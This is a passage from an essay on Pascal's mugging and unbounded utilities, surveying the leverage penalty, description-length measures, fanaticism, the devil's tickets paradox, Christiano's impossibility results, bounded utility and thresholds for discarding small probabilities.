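Mennen thought that such a division, which mathematicians call a finite measure, makes it much more reasonable to add up the value of everyone's experiences. If there is a limit to how good an experience can be, the weighted total is also limited, so expected utility always converges.

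Suppose the agent believes its share of reality is 10^−100, and the mugger says he controls minds whose combined share is 3↑↑↑3 times as large. Because all the shares add up to 1, he can be right only if the agent's share is at most 1/3↑↑↑3, which is far smaller than the agent believes. If the agent is right about its share, even the whole of reality is only 10^100 times that share. In Mennen's example, the agent gives the mugger's story a probability below 10^−100 and therefore keeps its money.

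Mennen was still unsure whether any physical quantity gives each experience a share of reality. Nobody can be certain that one does, so an agent also needs to know what to prefer if none does.

A commenter on the 2013 essay had suggested treating the shares as part of the agent's preferences. The agent has one unit of care to distribute among everyone who exists, and it values the mugger's beneficiaries by their total share of that care, which cannot exceed one. On this view, the leverage penalty reflects how little of its care the agent gives to its own five dollars, rather than a belief about the mugger.

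Mennen found this unconvincing. He asked why anyone should care more about an experience in one part of the universe than about the same experience in another, if neither part contains more of it. A reader answered that if every mathematical structure exists, there are infinitely many parts and nobody can care about all of them equally, so having preferences at all seems to require some weighting. Mennen replied that human values are complicated and that he did not expect any simple rule to capture them. The reader's argument is a good reason to want a weighting, but not a reason to choose any particular one.

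### Shares that depend on description length

The division could also be unequal. In Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA*, which is based partly on ideas from Wei Dai, an observer's share depends on how easy that observer is to describe. The name combines the universal distribution, which is Solomonoff's measure, with the "absolute self-selection assumption". Under this assumption, you reason as if your present moment of experience were randomly selected from all such moments, weighted by their shares.

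A moment's share is roughly 2^−n, where n is the length in bits of its shortest description. Finney suspects that the shortest descriptions of observers like us have two parts, a program that generates a universe and a program that finds the observer in it. If the first program takes K bits and the second takes L bits, the share is about 2^−(K + L). Each exact copy of an experience adds to its share.

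A typical person among N has a share equal to the combined prior, apart from a constant factor. But the mugger's target has a short description. If that description takes 50 bits, the target's share is 2^(−K − 50), however large N is.

One commenter on the 2013 essay therefore pointed out that the scheme does not stop the mugger if the agent uses the shares as probabilities but still counts each life saved as one. The offer is then worth N × 2^(−K − 50) lives, which grows with N. The solution is to weight the lives by their shares as well. The shares of all N beneficiaries cannot add up to more than 1, so the mugger again gains nothing by promising to save more people.

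Another commenter asked why a single moment of experience could not be arbitrarily blissful, and what would happen to an agent that counts paperclips. The reply conceded that unlimited bliss would make utility unbounded again, and suggested that the agent should add up the paperclips' shares instead of counting them. The scheme therefore limits how much numbers matter, but like the leverage penalty it needs a separate limit on the intensity of experience.

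Its main advantage over an equal division is that it works in an infinite universe. A location far from any natural starting point takes many bits to specify, so distant observers have smaller and smaller shares, and the total stays finite. The drawback is that some people count for more than others merely because they are easier to find. If "beside the largest obelisk in the universe" is a short description, people could increase their own importance by building a larger obelisk.

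A later critic also doubted that anybody knows what the scheme implies. The shares depend on which universal computer defines description length, and nobody can find the shortest program for a human experience. That program might not describe a universe and an observer as two separate parts. The same doubt applies to the mugger's case, since the figure of 50 bits for finding his target is only a guess.

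### Ordinary decisions in a vast world

The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a related difficulty in 2022, in an online discussion of whether utilities can be unbounded. Someone had suggested that a leverage penalty might make enormous payoffs improbable enough to be harmless. Christiano thought a penalty might suit the claim that one person's decision is unlikely to have a giant impact, but not comparisons between whole universes. He argued that if one pivotal decision can affect 3↑↑↑3 people, then 3↑↑↑3 people can also be in ordinary situations, making separate but correlated decisions about things like what to eat, so the stakes of everything are similarly vast.

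Christiano said some universes with 3↑↑↑3 people seem only about 2^1000 times less likely than ours. Suppose a better sandwich is worth a millionth of a life, and that in one of those universes 3↑↑↑3 people choose their lunch exactly as you do. Choosing well is then worth about 3↑↑↑3 × 2^−1000 × 10^−6 lives, which is still practically 3↑↑↑3. The leverage penalty does not reduce this, because each person chooses only one sandwich, so nobody has unusual influence.

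This makes the mugger less special, since ordinary reasons now matter on the same scale as his offer. Christiano thought it plausible that a universe with 3↑↑↑3 people would also contain roughly 3↑↑↑3 who wrongly believe they are at a pivotal moment. Their total sacrifice for that belief is comparable in scale to the stakes of the real pivotal moment. A pivotal moment should therefore dominate a decision only when there is normal evidence for it. He noted that this gives sensible behaviour under much weaker assumptions than a strong leverage penalty.

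But it does not make the sum finite, and Christiano thought the expected number of happy people already diverges under his actual beliefs. His own answer was that if one universe is 10^10 times the size of another, he might care about it twice as much, or hardly any more, but not 10^10 times as much. Each life then counts for less in a larger universe, so a universe of 3↑↑↑3 people can still be 2^−1000 times as probable as ours without dominating every choice.

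## Gambles with stated odds, and the rival of bounded utility

The leverage penalty changes only the agent's beliefs, whereas caring less about each life in a larger universe, as Christiano suggested, changes its values. The penalty can make the agent doubt that a stranger has a vast prize to give away, but it doesn't help the agent decide whether to take a gamble when it already knows the prize and the odds. The later essay in defence of extreme disbelief concedes this, and the paradox it starts from shows that such gambles are awkward for any theory.

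### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas present the paradox as a story. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1%.

| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
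|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 50% |
| 2,301 | 10^2,301 | about 10% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 0.0045% |

Every trade looks worth taking, but after 10,000 of them your chance of living past tonight is about one in 22,000. In the original story the devil goes on to 50,000 trades, after which your chance is less than one in 10^21.

An agent that maximises expected years of life accepts every trade, because each one multiplies the expectation by 10 × 0.999 = 9.99. A leverage penalty might make it doubt that the tickets are genuine, but the story stipulates that they are. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory that ranks such prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Their exact definitions of recklessness and timidity are:

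- Recklessness: for any finite good and any probability above zero, however small, there is a larger finite good such that getting it with that probability is better than getting the original good for certain.
- Timidity: however small a percentage you choose, there is some prize, at some probability, that is at least as good as any other finite prize whose probability is lower by that percentage.

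The proof generalises the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, you can always cut the chance of a prize by some small fixed percentage and make up for it with a larger prize. Enough cuts bring the chance as close to zero as you like. If betterness is transitive, the last ticket in the chain is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

Few decision theorists want to give up transitivity, so the choice is usually between recklessness and timidity. The agent in *Pascal's Muggle* is reckless because it values lives linearly and maximises expected utility. It would accept every trade the devil offered if it believed the tickets were genuine.

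### Two ways to go wrong

Timidity is harder to accept when the trades risk very little. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of setting off a machine that saves 1,000 lives. Somebody modifies the machine so that 99% of the time it runs, it saves 10,000 lives, and the rest of the time it saves 999. A second modification raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. Each change multiplies the likely benefit by ten and, at worst, means one fewer life saved. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A theory on which a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives is never better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000 has to reject at least one of these modifications, though none of them seems objectionable.

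A different problem for reckless theories is that they imply some gambles are better than every prize they could pay. For any good x₀, a reckless theory implies that there is a good x₁ so large that a half chance of it is better than x₀ for certain, a good x₂ so large that a quarter chance of it is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. Suppose a gamble pays x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on. The chance of x₂ alone makes this gamble better than x₁ for certain, the chance of x₃ alone makes it better than x₂ for certain, and the same holds for every later prize.

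The gamble is therefore better than every prize it could yield. Whatever you won, you would want to exchange it for another ticket, and would even give up something extra to do so. It seems obvious that one prospect is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other, but by that principle this gamble is better than itself. Economists have known a version of this problem for centuries as the St Petersburg paradox. Beckstead and Thomas show that it arises for any reckless theory, whether or not the theory uses expected utility.

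Beckstead and Thomas also show that a reckless agent must prefer any nonzero chance of an infinite good to any guaranteed finite good. An agent could avoid this by giving infinite goods a probability of zero, as the essay on extreme disbelief proposes. Beckstead and Thomas think that would be irrational, since many astrophysicists believe the universe is infinite.

### The defence of fanaticism

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) argues that we should accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, because the alternatives are worse. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on either bednets that are certain to prevent one death from malaria or research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future of the universe. The research has perhaps one chance in 10^100 of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. A large enough finite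 number of lives would raise the same question.

The research has the higher expected value. Wilkinson admits that he finds choosing it counterintuitive, but he thinks such intuitions deserve little weight because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

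Some philosophers answer that maximising expected value makes sense only over many repetitions, and that nobody lives long enough for a gamble with a one in 10^100 chance to succeed. Wilkinson grants that this may matter for choices about your own life, but replies that how well the world goes depends on many people's decisions, and if enough of them take long shots, some will succeed. This reply is less persuasive when the chance is one in 10^100, because people on Earth will never make nearly enough decisions for even one such gamble to be likely to succeed.

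He also uses a chain like the devil's, but concedes that somebody might reject one of its steps without much embarrassment. He puts more weight on the other consequences of avoiding fanaticism. For example, a theory that avoids it must either reverse some preferences between gambles when every payoff grows by the same factor, or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability.

Another problem is that the right choice can depend on events the donor cannot affect. If there is a limit to how good the world can be, the value of saving a life depends on how close the world already is to that limit. The donor might then have to find out how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. Worse, the theory may imply that a donor who is uncertain about the past should choose the bednets, even though she knows that she would choose the research whatever she learned.

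In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) shows that the general principles behind the argument from distant events and the argument from what the donor would learn are inconsistent with fanaticism too. Only restricted versions of the principles support fanaticism, and it is hard to see why someone should accept those but reject the general ones.

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) gives an argument that starts from concern for individuals. A simplified version compares a modest good for certain with a one in 1,000 chance of creating a vast number of happy people. A third option has 1,000 equally likely cases, and a different group of happy people comes into existence in each. Every group is large enough that its existence is better than the modest good, so the third option is better whichever case occurs.

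Now rearrange the groups so that all 1,000 exist together in one case and none exists in the others. Each possible person still has one chance in 1,000 of the same happy life. If nothing has changed for anybody, the new arrangement seems as good as the old one. The new arrangement is a one in 1,000 chance of a huge population, so that gamble must also be better than the modest good. The same reasoning works with a trillion cases.

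Tarsney finds this the most compelling argument for fanaticism but is not convinced, because the argument's principles contradict one another when gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. He concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to long shots and rules out only the most extreme forms of fanaticism and its opposite.

If the research could create 10^200 lives and Wilkinson's donor alone decided whether it did, the leverage penalty's bound of 100/N would put the prior chance of success at no more than 10^−198. Wilkinson's figure of one chance in 10^100 would then be much too high unless the donor had strong evidence for it. A defender of the penalty can therefore dispute that figure, but one who accepts it and values lives linearly must still choose the research.

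### A lottery that is better than itself

In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), Christiano reached a similar contradiction with very few assumptions. He does not assume that the agent has a utility function, that it can compare every pair of options or even that its preferences are transitive. His first result says that these conditions cannot all hold:

- The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
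- There is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last, so that the agent prefers an even chance of the next outcome (and otherwise nothing) to the present one for certain.
- If a lottery consists of other lotteries, replacing every part with something better makes the whole better, even if there are infinitely many parts.

To see why, suppose a lottery saves nobody with probability 1/2, one person with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, nine with probability 1/16, and so on. Replace each outcome with a coin flip between saving nobody and saving the next larger number. Saving nobody becomes an even chance of saving one person, saving one becomes an even chance of saving three, and saving three becomes an even chance of saving nine.

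Each replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery should be better than the original. But the two lotteries have identical probabilities. In the new one, the chance of saving one person is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, the chance of saving three is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and every later probability also matches the original. The chance of saving nobody is again 1/2. The agent therefore prefers the lottery to itself, which is a contradiction.

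One way out is to say that infinitely good lotteries cannot be compared. Christiano's stronger result makes this harder by including bad outcomes as well as good ones. Suppose the lottery saves 1 life with probability 1/2, kills 3 people with probability 1/4, saves 9 with probability 1/8, kills 27 with probability 1/16, and so on. Taken in pairs from the beginning, its contributions in lives are

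(1/2 − 3/4) + (9/8 − 27/16) + …

Every bracket is negative, so the lottery consists entirely of parts that are worse than nothing. But if the first outcome stands alone, the rest pair up differently:

1/2 + (−3/4 + 9/8) + (−27/16 + 81/32) + …

Every part is now better than nothing. An agent that thinks mixtures of bad lotteries are bad and mixtures of good lotteries are good has to judge this lottery both worse and better than nothing. If each outcome were exactly twice as important as the last, the contributions would be 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 − …, which is half the series in Mennen's account of the mugging among copies.

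Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utilities. He thinks anyone who cannot do that should consider no longer using probabilities to describe uncertainty, which is a lot to give up to keep linear utility.

### Could anyone believe in such a lottery?

A defender of the leverage penalty can reply that nobody will ever have reason to believe they face one of these lotteries. Christiano's first lottery has an infinite expectation, but the combined prior keeps the expected number of lives finite after any evidence the agent thought possible, so no such evidence could convince the agent that it faced the lottery.

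Suppose the agent initially gives the nth prize a probability of 1/3^n, while the lottery supposedly offers it with probability 1/2^n. To believe in the lottery, the agent would have to raise its probability for the nth prize by a factor of (3/2)^n. This factor is about 4 × 10^17 for the hundredth prize, and it grows without limit. Evidence that the agent thought it had a one in a billion chance of seeing cannot raise any probability by more than a factor of a billion.

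One participant in the discussion with Christiano raised a related objection, that the proof assumes an agent who can face each of infinitely many lotteries can also face a mixture of all of them. A suitable prior might rule the mixture out. Christiano answered that an agent with such a prior still has inconsistent preferences about the thought experiment. If you preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, you would not feel better on hearing that B can never happen in the real world.

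Others suggested that an agent should consider only finitely many outcomes. Christiano doubted that this restriction could last, because parents affect every decision their child might later face. If the child could face infinitely many different gambles, the parents already face a mixture of all of them.

The defender's reply seems adequate for an agent that only needs to choose its next action, provided that the sum is finite. That requires a limit on the value at stake for each person, and an agent that judges each act by its own effects instead of choosing a policy for all its copies. But the reply doesn't help with the devil's tickets, because each of them has a finite expectation. Overcoming a penalty of about 10^−10,000 takes some 33,000 bits of evidence, well within the ceiling Yudkowsky set for a human lifetime. An agent that somehow received that evidence would make the trades.

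### What a bound on utility buys

Christiano's results do not apply to an agent with a bounded utility function, because its utility cannot keep doubling forever from one outcome to the next. Such an agent also needs no special prior, so it can believe the physicist's equations about dark energy, or the mugger's display in the sky, on ordinary evidence.

One commenter on Mennen's 2017 post argued that the strongest reason to bound utility comes from asking why a rational agent should have a utility function at all. The usual answer is a theorem showing that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. The best-known version, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, takes probabilities as given and covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. The statistician Leonard Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities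 from preferences. It also covers infinite gambles, and the utility functions it produces are always bounded.

The bound follows from a condition related to the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would prefer A to B whether or not some event occurs, you should prefer A to B now. With unbounded utility, two gambles could both have infinite expected utility even though one always yields more utility than the other. Savage's conditions would require you to prefer that one, but equal expected utilities would require you to be indifferent. The commenter concluded that Yudkowsky was relying on unbounded utility in exactly the cases where no theorem supports it. Mennen replied that defenders of unbounded utility usually say their theory only has to cover gambles they could come to believe in, so Savage's theorem doesn't settle the matter for them.

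Mennen preferred to argue from a choice with unremarkable odds. Humanity can either become a civilisation of 10^100 people with long, happy lives, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of 10^102 such people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. Linear utility favours the gamble, because 0.1 × 10^102 is ten times 10^100. Mennen expected almost everyone to think the gamble crazy. The leverage penalty does not stop an agent that knows the odds and values lives linearly from taking it. Even if the penalty made the agent doubt the larger number, seven bits of evidence would overcome a factor of 100.

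Some readers answered that extinction is bad in itself, apart from the lives it prevents. For linear utility to favour the certain civilisation, extinction would have to be as bad as losing more than 10^101 additional lives. Mennen replied that any fixed penalty becomes negligible if both populations are large enough. Another reader was tentatively willing to gamble, and suspected that people reject the offer because they compare 100 with 102 and overlook what the exponents mean. That may explain part of the reaction, but many people would probably still refuse after doing the arithmetic.

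Mennen saw Yudkowsky's unease about paying the mugger after the sky opens as another sign of bounded utility, because an agent with linear utility would not feel uneasy.

### How low the bound must be

Whether a bound stops the mugger depends on where it lies, as Wilkinson notes in passing. A simple bounded function gives saving n lives a value of

n / (1 + n/B).

While n is far below B, this is almost exactly n, so the agent cares about ten times as much about 20,000 lives as about 2,000. As n grows, the value approaches B but never reaches it. If the mugger's story has probability q, paying him is worth at most q × B lives, whatever number he names. Suppose again that five dollars would otherwise save a thousandth of a life. The agent then acts as follows when the promise is large enough to bring it close to the bound:

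| Bound B, in lives | Mugger with q = 10^−301 | Mugger with q = 10^−12 | Mennen's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | refuses | refuses | the certain civilisation |
| 10^50 | refuses | pays | the certain civilisation |
| 10^150 | refuses | pays | the gamble |
| 10^400 | pays | pays | the gamble |

With this function, any bound below 10^101 gives the answer Mennen expects in his example and is low enough to stop a mugger whose story takes 1,000 bits to describe. But an agent that gives the story one chance in a trillion, which is still low by everyday standards, needs a bound below a billion lives to refuse the mugger.

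A bound that low has consequences most people would reject. If B is 10^8, saving all eight billion people on Earth is worth less than twice as much as saving 100 million, and saving 16 billion is worth only 0.6% more than saving eight billion. A bounded agent therefore also needs a good reason to give the mugger a very low probability, though that probability need not shrink as he names larger numbers.

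Raising the bound only moves the strange verdicts to larger numbers. Beckstead and Thomas imagine an agent for whom 10^10 years of happy life come very close to the bound. It must choose between two bets on a fair coin. One gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails, while the other gives 10^80 happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. The agent chooses the first bet, giving up an even chance of a vastly longer life to avoid a possible extra hour of misery. If there is also a limit to how bad things can be, the agent may risk the suffering of 10^80 people instead of 10^10 so that one person might enjoy an extra pleasant day.

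An agent with bounded utility can also favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was as good as the present, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide centuries of misery. If the records are true, the world's value is already close to the upper limit, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. The agent may therefore prefer a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

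Bounded utility can also conflict with the interests of everyone affected. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that bounded theories sometimes recommend options that are better for no one and worse for some, if the value of a population is the sum of the value in its members' lives. Suppose a coin decides which of two equally large groups gets ten extra years of life each. The alternative is to give both groups eleven years on heads and nothing on tails. The alternative gives everyone an even chance of eleven years instead of ten, so everyone has reason to want it. But an agent close enough to its upper limit of utility prefers the first option, which is certain to help one group, because helping the second group as well would add so little utility.

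A bounded theory of value may not protect you from the mugger if you are unsure that it is right. Suppose you are 99% sure that value is bounded and 1% sure that it is linear, and you weigh the theories by how likely they are to be true. The linear theory then contributes 0.01 × q × N lives to the expected value of the mugger's offer, and he can make that number as large as he likes. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who handles moral uncertainty in this way, and gives recklessness any credence at all, must be reckless. This objection is much weaker if the bound simply expresses what the agent wants, as Mennen intends, because an agent can have a preference without regarding it as a theory that might be false.

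### Discarding small probabilities

A less drastic remedy is to keep linear utility and ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. An agent with a threshold of one in a billion would ignore a mugger with one chance in a trillion of telling the truth, whatever he promised.

The simple version fails because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely you describe it. A guaranteed extra year of life can be described as a trillion slightly different possible years, each with a chance of about one in a trillion, and an agent that ignored each of them would see no value in the year. It could also ignore a billion separate dangers, each with a chance of one in ten billion, although together they could amount to a 10% risk.

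Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the best and worst tails of a gamble instead of individual outcomes, and considering those tails only to break ties. This avoids the problem of description, but it makes the threshold very important. A chance just below the threshold of improving 10^80 lives is then no better than a chance just above it of improving one life. The rule also allows gambles almost as extreme as those it forbids. With a threshold of 0.00001, the agent would still give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance of a sufficiently large one.

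Some defenders of a threshold for ignoring small probabilities argue that people cannot be expected to tell very small probabilities from zero. Wilkinson replies that if you may ignore probabilities below the threshold because you can't distinguish them from zero, you may also ignore those slightly above it because you can't distinguish them from the threshold, and so on until you may ignore everything. Defenders therefore need a reason to put the threshold in one place rather than another. Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, proposes setting it at the probability that the agent's own reasoning has failed. An agent with this threshold would ignore most muggers, but if its chance of such a failure were one in a million, it would also ignore a one in two million chance that an asteroid will destroy the Earth, however good the astronomers' measurements were.
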